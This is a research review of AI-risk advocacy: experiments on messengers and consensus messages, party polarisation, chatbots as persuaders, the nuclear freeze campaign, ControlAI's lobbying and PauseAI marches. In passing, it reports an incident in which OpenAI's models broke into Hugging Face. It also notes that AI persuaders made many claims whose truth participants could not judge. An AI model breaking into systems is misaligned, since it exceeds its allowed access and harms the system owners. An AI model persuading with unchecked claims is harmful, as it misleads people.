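Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, compared scientists with journalists as sources of information about AI. They analysed answers from 2,142 Americans, most of whom had read one of four short texts about AI and energy. The rest were a control group and read nothing. Two texts described how AI could cut the energy that buildings use, and two warned that AI could consume as much electricity as a whole country. In each pair, one text cited a scientist or a scientific study, and the other gave the same information but cited a news article.

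Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group's average was 8.5, and the table shows how far each text moved ratings from that baseline.

| Text | Citing science | Citing a news article |
|---|---|---|
| AI can save energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a great deal of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the text mattered far more than its source. The warning that cited a scientist raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 7.6 points. The news version seems to have raised it by less, but the difference could be due to chance. Preference for an AI-enabled fridge was the only one of the many outcomes that differed clearly by source, and one such result among so many is probably due to chance.

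The two versions differed by only a few words, and few people have strong feelings about an unnamed scientist or newspaper. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested a sharper contrast. In the study, 1,601 Americans saw an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average. Although 92% of the people who saw a label believed it, the labels had no clear effect on opinions, on how accurate people thought the message was, or on whether they intended to share it.

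Outside a survey, people may read a leaflet only if they recognize the name at the top. The name could therefore matter even if survey results suggest that the arguments matter more.

### Messages about scientific agreement

A campaign can also cite scientists as a group. According to the gateway belief model, developed for climate change, people who learn that scientists agree about a problem change their own beliefs about it and then become more willing to support action. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments that applied the model to AI. Messages about scientific agreement increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. The experiments measured support for beneficial AI rather than action against its risks.

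The gains were also indirect. The messages made people think that scientists agreed more. People who thought so held more favourable beliefs about AI and felt more hope, and both were associated with more support. The researchers could randomly assign the messages but not the beliefs or the hope, so the later steps are less certain than the first. Hope played a larger part among people who thought scientists work together effectively, while beliefs about AI played a larger part among people who doubted it.

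Researchers still disagree about the model in its original field. Landrum and Slater describe failed attempts to repeat its results and criticism of its statistics. Opponents can also attack a claim of consensus. *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which brief exposure to climate misinformation lowered people's estimates of how much scientists agree and, in some cases, their willingness to take collective action.

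AI experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. A campaign about extinction can truthfully say that many experts take the danger seriously, but it can't cite near-unanimous agreement, as climate campaigners can.

### Why expert warnings can fail

Expert opinion did worst of all the arguments in AI Impacts' polls. In Engagious' first dial tests, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. These results may have different causes.

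The poll result may come from the low figures that the argument quoted, "0.4% to 5%" in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 11%, the participants' median, hears that experts put it at 5% and averages the two figures. Her estimate falls to 8%, while the estimate of someone who started at 1% rises to 3%. If this explanation is right, people lowered their estimates because they trusted the experts. People who distrusted the experts would have had little reason to change their answers.

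AI Impacts could test this explanation by checking whether people whose estimates started below 5% raised them. A reader of the polls suggested testing the effect of quoting named experts who give higher estimates, such as the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In the meantime, campaigners who quote 5% to a worried audience may be reassuring them.

Distrust of the industry more naturally explains the executives' failure. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that describing AI as dangerous reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps those companies raise money. Listeners can therefore see a chief executive's warning as advertising. Employees who have resigned in order to speak are harder to accuse of this.

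Voters distrust the AI industry. Common Dreams reports a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, in which about 85% were concerned about AI companies and executives spending money to influence the midterm elections. Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strong AI rules, ran the poll with Data for Progress. About 60% or more in each state also agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival. If both figures are right, at least 45% of these voters hold both views, so many people evidently don't need to trust AI companies to worry about AI.

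But distrust of the industry doesn't explain why the warnings failed with conservatives in particular. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans viewed AI companies about equally favorably in 2024, and that Democrats' opinions have since fallen while Republicans' have risen. If distrust were the main reason, liberals should have been harder to convince. Perhaps conservatives saw the warnings as a Democratic cause. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*), and Amodei's company, Anthropic, had a public dispute with his administration earlier in 2026. This is only a guess, since the evidence comes from a few small focus groups.

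Executives' warnings could also lower support for regulation among people who believe them. In a survey described in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less likely to support regulation, and people who trusted the government to regulate it were more likely to. An executive who seems frank about the danger might lead listeners to trust the company to handle it. The survey found only a correlation, though, so it can't show that raising trust in companies would lower support for regulation.

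### Party cues

A party cue is a sign of which side a party takes, such as a senator's name on a bill. With a cue, a voter who hasn't read a bill on superintelligence can still judge it by who proposed it. But cues can also turn a shared concern into one party's cause. Democrats and Republicans differed little over global warming in the late 1990s but were far apart a decade later. When Goldwert and colleagues later tested their 17 climate messages, most had little effect on Republicans.

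Opinion on AI may be starting to divide in the same way. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, but in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI (*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, 2026). By the autumn of 2026 Democrats were clearly more worried, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll that The Pulse of NH describes.

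| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC (Labow), September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| AI is bad for society | ABC News and others, October 2026 | 63% | 47% |
| AI brings a high risk of human extinction | ABC News and others, October 2026 | 40% | 24% |

Because Pew asked a different question, the figures can't show how fast the gap has grown. They also don't show that party leaders caused it. Axios (2026) suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring Republicans. In May, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Axios also notes that younger voters, who lean left, are anxious about entry-level jobs. That anxiety would widen the gap even if party leaders had no influence.

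Republicans and Democrats still partly agree about AI. More than half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and similar shares of both parties want the government to make human control a priority. In Labow's figures, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A campaign can still ask for something both sides want, such as safety tests, even though they disagree about how serious the danger is.

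State legislators also did not start out divided by party over AI. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 of them in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support from both parties at first, partly because neither party was yet identified with the issue. They argue that agreement can break down over how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who speaks for it, and which existing policy area it becomes attached to. They say academics can keep both parties' support, while civil rights groups and technology executives can provoke one party into opposition. That is consistent with the executives' warnings failing with conservatives. But only about 2% of the invited legislators responded, and the case studies covered only laws that had passed, where compromise had evidently worked.

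An obvious response is to find messengers on both sides. In May 2026 more than 60 people affiliated with Trump, including Steve Bannon, urged the White House to review the most powerful AI models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). AI safety groups ask for much the same thing, but these conservatives justified it by warning about the power of "unelected elites".

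There is little evidence on how well such messengers persuade. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, voters agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI. The three statements had different content, so voters may have been responding to the opinions rather than the speakers. A fair test would attribute the same statement to Hawley for some people and to Bernie Sanders for others.

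A messenger from the other party doesn't always cause a backlash. In Page and Ruebeck's climate experiment, an invitation from a Democrat made even Republican-leaning people slightly more likely to email Congress. But a politician's endorsement can hurt a campaign even if it brings in more supporters. In an invented example, a campaign writes to 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans, and 2% of each group sign its petition. A Democratic senator's endorsement raises the Democrats' rate to 4% and lowers the Republicans' to 1%. The campaign gets 50 signatures instead of 40, but the Republican share falls from half to a fifth. That could leave the campaign worse off if its bill needs Republican votes.

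### AI systems as persuaders

A campaign could also use a chatbot as its messenger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes an experiment on real donations with 2,888 people. Some messaged with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. Others messaged with an AI model, and a control group had a conversation on an unrelated topic. Everyone could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the average gift was 6.6 pence higher among people who talked to a canvasser and 21.3 pence higher among those who talked to the AI. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

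The AI chose its own words, so this comparison varied the message as well as the messenger. In the experiments on opinions, the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while champion debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

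Cheap persuasion of this kind could help small groups compete with richer opponents. A campaign for tighter AI rules has good reason to want that help. Common Dreams reported that political funds linked to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $55 million on the 2026 elections. But the companies that build the best models can also decide which positions those models will produce arguments for, so the campaign could depend on the firms it wants to restrain.

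Accuracy is a further problem. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and participants could barely tell true claims from false ones. A campaign that asks people to believe its claims about extinction would have to check what its chatbot tells them.

The most serious objection is that people may stop trusting a campaign against AI risk if it uses AI to persuade them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. People judged the organisation more harshly when the contact came from a chatbot instead of a person, by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.48 in Britain. The penalty was larger among people who saw AI as risky. It was an estimated 0.8 points for those who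 saw AI as extremely risky, and a campaign on AI risk depends on such people.

This is consistent with the finding that labels don't change how persuasive a message is, because an argument can change someone's mind while lowering their opinion of whoever sent it. The penalty may be smaller in practice, since participants imagined a campaign they disagreed with, and supporters may be more forgiving of their own side. A campaign that hid its chatbot would still face the penalty if people found out.

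The advantage of using AI may also shrink as people learn to be wary of it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in which short warnings reduced AI's effect on attitudes and beliefs by about 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). A campaign on AI risk would probably want to spread such warnings, which would make its own chatbot less persuasive.

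## What have public campaigns achieved in practice?

The largest street protests over AI risk have drawn about 1,000 people, and campaigners have persuaded more than a hundred British politicians to sign a statement about extinction. So far, no law or company pause has clearly resulted from their work. The American nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s was far larger, and it is still hard to separate what it changed from what would have changed anyway.

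### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, drafted an appeal with a single demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with new missiles and aircraft built mainly to carry them. The demand was short enough to print on a ballot paper, and people could vote on it without understanding missile ranges.

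On 12 June 1982 about a million people marched in New York against the arms race. That autumn ten states held non-binding referendums on the freeze, and voters approved it in all of them except Arizona. The House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one later that year. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 of the 50 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it.

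In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which went further than a freeze by abolishing a whole class of missiles. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, credits mass protest with creating the pressure that led to this treaty and to the partial test ban of 1963. The timing partly supports this, because Reagan proposed talks on cutting long-range missiles in May 1982, as the freeze campaign was gaining support. But by 1987 the campaign had faded and Gorbachev had come to power, and Wilson offers no comparison to separate the protesters' influence from Gorbachev's.

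The campaign did not have to change many minds. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies, reports that 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze. Support differed little by sex, age, income or education and had held firm since 1945. A shift in opinion therefore cannot explain why so many people acted in 1982. Possible explanations include Reagan's military build-up, the simplicity of the demand and the ease of voting for it. Even then, most people only told pollsters that they agreed, and did not write letters, join an organisation or sign a petition.

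### What activists and survivalists believed

Some people who feared nuclear war campaigned to prevent it, while others built shelters, stored food and planned how to evacuate their families. In 1983 the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw examined which beliefs went with each response. The table is based on Fiske's summary of their findings.

| Question | Antinuclear activists | Survivalists |
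|---|---|---|
| Can people prevent nuclear war? | Yes | No |
| Can people survive it? | No | Yes |
| Who is responsible? | Governments create the risk, and citizens should prevent it | Historical forces |
| How much control do they have over their own lives? | A good deal | Little |

Both groups thought they could do something about the danger. The activists expected protection to come from politics, while the others expected it to come from a well-stocked cellar. Witte's model of fear appeals would count both responses as danger control, but only the activists were taking part in collective action.

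A warning about AI could therefore fail to prompt collective action if people think they can protect themselves individually. The workers in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups resemble survivalists in this respect, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who reads that AI will take her job may well sign up for a coding course if she sees one advertised. Warnings of extinction have an advantage here, since few people can imagine preparing for it at home.

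But campaigning may partly cause these beliefs. A person who has campaigned for two years has a good reason to tell a researcher that campaigns can prevent war. Fiske also reports that activists had friends and relatives who supported their activism and tended to be active in other causes themselves, so believing that war could be prevented was only one of several ways they differed from other people.

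*Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* describes an experiment from the same period that did change how frightened people were. Fear increased activism among women and reduced it among men, so an average across both sexes could have hidden both effects. In a statistical model of the same data, people's intentions depended directly on denial and on their sense of power over political events.

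### What *The Day After* changed

On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. More than 80 million Americans watched it. Many people expected it to turn viewers against nuclear weapons, and dozens of studies tested whether it had.

*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast of *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, and again afterwards. After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of surviving one lower, and had less desire to survive one. They also felt less able to help prevent it, but were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

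That combination counts somewhat against the view that frightening people without showing them a remedy makes them give up. But intending to act is easier than acting, and Fiske reports that after the film people telephoned antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information, and did not flood the White House or Congress with letters or calls. The extra concern faded within weeks.

Multiple studies also found that *The Day After* had no effect on people's views about arms control. Support for a nuclear freeze was already at 77%, so the film had little room to raise it. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) used random national telephone surveys, conducted before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast, and found no new antinuclear crusade. The one surprising change was increased support for President Reagan, whose policies the freeze campaign opposed.

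The film may have mattered more through its effect on Reagan. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) presents it as one of several events in the autumn of 1983 that led him to reverse his rhetoric and policy. Others included a Soviet false alarm and a NATO exercise that Soviet leaders mistook for preparation for war. The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* quotes Reagan's diary, where he wrote that the film left him greatly depressed. But he concluded in the diary that the country must do everything it could to have a deterrent, which was also his argument for building more weapons.

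The studies show how easily a researcher can misjudge a campaign's effect. Many of the changes Schofield and Pavelchak found also appeared in people who had not seen the film, apparently because the publicity had reached them. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would have missed those changes. Comparing opinions before and after the broadcast might exaggerate the film's effect, because Soviet negotiators walked out of missile talks in Geneva three days later, which alone could have made people think about war. The film also cannot explain the freeze campaign's rise, because the march and the referendums took place the year before.

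### Whether the nuclear case applies to AI

The nuclear freeze campaign seems to show that warnings of mass death can mobilise the public. In Fiske's review, about 70% of Americans rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, and about a million people still demonstrated in New York.

The usual objection is that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown what the danger looked like. Americans had seen photographs of the ruined cities, many remembered the Second World War, and some had hidden under school desks during air-raid drills. On this view, the nuclear freeze campaign is evidence that concrete messages work, but it provides little evidence about messages on AI, where no comparable catastrophe has ever happened.

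Memory can't be the whole explanation. It was fresher in the late 1960s than in 1982, yet nuclear activism was weak between 1963 and 1980, the period Boyer describes in *From Activism to Apathy*. The 1963 treaty banned atmospheric tests, which had put radioactive fallout into children's milk, but let the superpowers keep testing underground. An everyday harm largely disappeared, and much of the protest went with it, while the arsenals grew. Campaigners who hope that rules on chatbots will lead to rules on more dangerous AI might take that as a warning.

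Decades after Hiroshima, most Americans' idea of nuclear war was still fairly abstract. When researchers telephoned people in the early 1980s and asked what they imagined when they thought of nuclear war, the answers contained about twice as much abstract content as concrete. One person said, "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up." Activists had more detailed images of bodies, screaming and rubble. Those images may have moved them to act, but activists also thought about nuclear war every day, which would make anyone's images more detailed.

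Much of the film is set in Lawrence, Kansas, which made it more concrete for people there. David Longhurst, then the mayor, said in The Nation's *It's Time to Face Up to Our Nuclear Reality* (2018) that the film was personal for residents. A film about AI could make an invented disaster vivid in the same way, but it couldn't prove that such a disaster is possible, whereas the bomb had already proved this for nuclear weapons. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face provides some evidence that an AI disaster is possible, though nobody died.

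The nuclear freeze campaign therefore shows that a mass movement can form even when the danger is extinction, but it is much weaker evidence that describing extinction would start one.

### Lobbying British politicians

ControlAI, the British nonprofit that warns openly of extinction, has the most detailed record of any AI campaign. lgonza (2026) reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that 125 politicians had signed its statement by 5 May 2026, sixteen months after the campaign began with no contacts in Parliament. The statement calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems and mentions the risk of extinction. The figures are ControlAI's own, and lgonza declares a conflict of interest as a member of a community that ControlAI staff helped to found.

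About three staff members did most of the work by writing to politicians to ask for meetings. Of the politicians they met who had not already supported the cause, 48.5% signed. ControlAI also has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them British. The British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, and the campaign credits those emails with between 5 and 10 signatures.

By these figures, a signature took about two meetings or between 1,000 and 2,000 emails. That fits what congressional staff say about visits counting for more than form letters. But politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation, so the comparison overstates the effect of meetings. At a 48.5% success rate, the 160 or so meetings would have produced only about 78 signatures. Many of the other signatories presumably signed when ControlAI first wrote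 to them, which suggests that simply asking was often enough.

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and puts it at or near the top for speed. The result depends on whom one counts. ControlAI's total includes 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and only about half of the other 93 sit in the House of Commons.

| Campaign | Commitment | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
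|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Sign a statement on AI extinction risk | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | Support a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | Support a referendum on the European Union | 87 | 12 months | 87 |

Counting only MPs, ControlAI gained support about as fast as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge. It still did well, because the other two campaigns took up causes that MPs already knew, and Zero Hour had 75,000 registered supporters. All eight comparison campaigns were also fairly successful.

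lgonza credits ControlAI with two debates in the House of Lords and with helping to draft an amendment that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment in March 2026, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, another of the eight campaigns, succeeded completely. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, and Britain passed its Climate Change Act in 2008.

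lgonza counts at least 530 meetings between ministers and AI companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. Backbench MPs can embarrass a government and amend its bills, but ministers decide which ones it introduces.

ControlAI has expanded abroad. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) puts the total at 279 lawmakers and more than 90 American congressional offices by March 2026. The report also says ControlAI's work led to a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. ControlAI staff testified at them, so the organization was clearly involved, but Parliament might have held such hearings in 2026 anyway.

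### Marches in London and San Francisco

Protests about AI were tiny until recently. *One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026), written by the group's director, says that as of a year earlier, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. The table lists the main marches of 2026. Counts of the same march vary so much that small differences in turnout between marches aren't meaningful.

| March | Main demand | Estimates of attendance |
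|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February | Chief executives should publicly support a pause | About 300 (PauseAI UK), 500 (Pull the Plug), "thousands" (an Extinction Rebellion volunteer) |
| San Francisco, 21 March | Each company should agree to pause if all the others do | 200 (Understanding AI), "dozens" (local television) |
| San Francisco, 11 July | The same | Low hundreds (a marcher) |
| San Francisco, 17 September | A pause, a global treaty and a local state of emergency | Dozens (Africanews) |
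| London, 21 November | A pause | "Hundreds" (Yeni Şafak), roughly 1,000 (ETV Bharat) |
| London, 5 December | Regulation led by the public | Hundreds (Anews) |

Miller counts the most people present at any one moment, whereas Pull the Plug's figure for February may include everyone who came during the day. That difference wouldn't explain the "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026). In San Francisco, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens of people outside the first office on the route in March, while the event page of the organisers, Stop The AI Race, lists 189 attendees. If that list is accurate, the figure of 200 is probably close.

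The London protests have grown. Miller estimated very roughly that attendance doubled every seven months, which would have taken it from 300 in February to about 720 in late November. ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London* (2026) gives a higher figure for the November march, although PauseAI UK organised that march itself and shared the February one with other groups. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes three November marchers, all of whom mentioned extinction.

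Two weeks later Pull the Plug, which focuses on existing harms, held its own march with the support of Amnesty International and Black Lives Matter UK. Opponents of data centres came from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff, according to Anews' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). The two marches allow a rough comparison between campaigns that lead with extinction and those that lead with everyday harms, and the extinction march seems to have been at least as large. But the organisers had different mailing lists and budgets, and turnout among a few hundred committed people is a poor guide to what would move the wider public.

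American protests show no clear growth since March. The September march was on a Thursday, which may have kept people away, and it also made more demands than before. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that protesters wanted a pause, a treaty, a declaration of an AI emergency by the city, and for the companies' employees to leave their jobs. The writer Robin Sloan joined the July march because its demand was so simple, and he writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. Sloan is only one marcher, but the freeze campaign also kept to a single demand.

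The same demand has produced the most direct response from a company. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet spent two and a half weeks on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office, asking it to stop releasing models if everyone else agreed to do the same. Four months later, a journalist asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would support a pause that all the other companies joined. He replied "I think so", according to Understanding AI. Trazzi counts this as a success, though the answer commits Hassabis to nothing until every rival agrees, and he may have held that view before the strike. Still, if each company said this publicly, it would be harder for any of them to say that the others would never stop.

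PauseAI UK's other work is smaller in scale, according to Miller. A film screening in Parliament attracted two MPs, one peer and four or five members of staff. About 20 volunteers give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and about 100 come fairly reliably when asked. The organisation costs around £100,000 a year to run.

Its best claim to have changed a company's conduct rests on an open letter from August 2025, in which 63 politicians criticised Google DeepMind for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving Britain's AI Security Institute access to it. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but Google had other reasons to cooperate, since the institute wanted access anyway and TIME had publicised the dispute.

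### Petitions and paid advertising

American campaigners have tried to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* announced more than 25,000 petitions, including over 3,000 from the districts of the three members of Congress who chair the commission. That averages about 1,000 per member, roughly the number of messages a member of Congress received in an ordinary week in 2013.

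The same organisation bought advertisements in Massachusetts asking constituents to call Lori Trahan, a congresswoman working on a bill to override state laws. In *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, MacKenzie reports over 4,000 signatures on a related petition. People signed it before the organisation announced the advertisements, so the signatures can't be used to judge whether the advertisements worked. The number of calls to Trahan's office would be a better measure.

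In April 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the plan to override state AI laws as a distant goal. The campaigners might claim some credit, but their petitions joined a side that was already winning. 99 senators had voted against a similar ban on such laws the year before, and many state politicians wanted to keep their own powers.

Advertising about extinction began before most of the marches. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) describes a small billboard campaign asking for a pause, which ran in London before that year's international summit on AI safety. ControlAI ran a larger one at the same time and has since paid YouTube creators to make videos. The billboards and videos leave no record of whether they led anyone to write to an MP.

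Evidence from elections suggests that advertising's effects may be brief. In 2006 Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied when and where a candidate's television advertisements ran in Texas. Support for him rose sharply where they ran, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week. A campaign on AI would probably do better to advertise just before a vote than to spread the same money over a year.

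### What would have happened anyway

The campaigns grew in a year when people had many other reasons to worry about AI. The Hugging Face incident and warnings from industry insiders both came before the November march in London. By December the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was calling for urgent regulation after an AI-enabled cyberattack on a government department, ETV Bharat reports. American workers had also become more afraid of losing their jobs to technology. If Britain now passes an AI law, several campaigns will be able to point to their work in the months before it, but the cyberattack could also explain the law.

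PauseAI UK expects this. Miller writes that AI progress will be the main cause of the group's growth, and that the group's job is to turn concern into organised action. On that view, rising attendance shows rising concern, and the group deserves credit only for marchers who would otherwise have stayed at home. His one piece of evidence that such marchers exist is a protest in February 2025. It was unusually small, and he had been too busy to put much work into it. This is a single case, but it suggests that concerned people don't gather unless somebody organises them.

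Better comparisons are possible, and some would cost very little.

| Activity | Useful comparison | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing politicians | Choose at random whom to approach first | Speeches, questions and votes on AI |
| Mass emails | Choose at random which politicians receive them | Votes on a particular bill |
| Advertisements | Choose at random which districts see them | Calls to politicians' offices |
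| Marches | Hold them in many cities on one day and compare wet places with dry ones | Local news coverage and later votes |

ControlAI could run the first of these. About 600 MPs have not signed its statement, and it could approach a random half of them this year and the rest next year. Questions in Parliament would be a better measure than signatures, because any MP can ask one, whereas nobody signs a statement without being asked. If 5% of the later group asked about the dangers of advanced AI, the study would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if about 11% or more of the earlier group did. A smaller effect could easily look like chance, and MPs talking to each other would make the difference even harder to detect.

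The effects of marches are harder to test. The method Madestam and colleagues used to study the Tea Party rallies relied on protests across the whole country on the same day. A researcher has almost nothing to compare when there is only one march in London and another in San Francisco.

### Whether disruptive protest helps or harms moderate groups

Members of the group Stop AI have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested some of them. Leicht fears that extreme protesters could discredit the experts working on the same problem. Others hope instead for a positive radical flank effect, in which a radical group makes moderate groups in the same movement look reasonable.

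Disruptive protest seems to hurt the movement that uses it. In experiments published in 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people who read about protesters blocking roads or damaging property identified less with the protesters and supported their movement less. They called this the activist's dilemma because the same tactics attract the most attention.

Radical tactics may help moderate groups, however. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments with 2,772 people on animal rights and climate campaigns. Support for a moderate group rose when participants also read about a group with radical tactics, but not when they read about one that only had radical demands. Participants saw the moderate group as less extreme beside people who destroyed property, even though its description stayed the same. So a group that asks politely for a worldwide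 ban on superintelligence may do little to make a call for safety tests look moderate.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which had taken no part. The average change was small, and other climate news in the same weeks could have affected both awareness and support.

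Violent protest is riskier. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that Democrats gained votes in places near nonviolent protests. He used rainfall to estimate the effect of the violent protests of April 1968 and concluded that they moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans.

None of these studies was about AI, and the benefit to moderate groups may not carry over, because it depends on people telling them apart from radical ones. British adults had known Friends of the Earth for decades before Just Stop Oil existed, but few could say how Stop AI differs from Stop the AI Race or PauseAI. Someone who reads that police have arrested "AI protesters" may blame all three.

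An experiment could test fairly cheaply whether disruptive protest helps moderate groups. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about a blockade of an office door, a lawful march or neither, then ask everyone to sign a moderate group's petition. Before being asked, half of the participants would read a sentence saying the group had no part in the blockade. If reading about the blockade increased signing only in that half, it would suggest that moderate groups can benefit from disruption as long as they visibly keep their distance from it.

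## What persuades AI researchers and engineers?

AI researchers seem to prefer technical warnings from other machine learning researchers, and they often object to fear and speculation. It's much less clear whether the texts they like change their minds. Only two of the studies described here, both small, gave researchers several readings to compare, and the one that measured beliefs before and after found no clear change. Researchers' estimates of extinction risk rose slightly between 2023 and 2024, but no large survey has measured their views since the security incidents of summer 2026.

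### Which introductions researchers liked

In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns picked authors at random from three major machine learning conferences and asked them to rate introductory material on AI safety. The 28 who took part scored each item from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

A series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt did best overall. A talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman came next, with similar results, followed by texts by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Participants tended to dislike Ajeya Cotra's essay, and Joseph Carlsmith's even more. Both essays were popular among effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, so campaigners' favourites may be a poor guide to what researchers will like.

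In their comments, participants repeatedly said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and a focus on existential risk or fear. Steinhardt himself has described a similar divide, summarised in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). In what he calls the engineering approach, people start from problems that existing systems have and ask which will get worse. In the philosophy approach, they start from very advanced systems and use thought experiments that would be implausible with current systems.

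But Steinhardt's posts contained no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentioned alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Researchers may have liked the posts because there was little in them to dispute. One reader of the results guessed that a typical researcher would finish the posts and continue their career unaffected. Another thought that an uncontroversial introduction might make researchers more receptive to the main argument months later. The study didn't measure whether anyone had changed their mind, so it can't show which reader was right.

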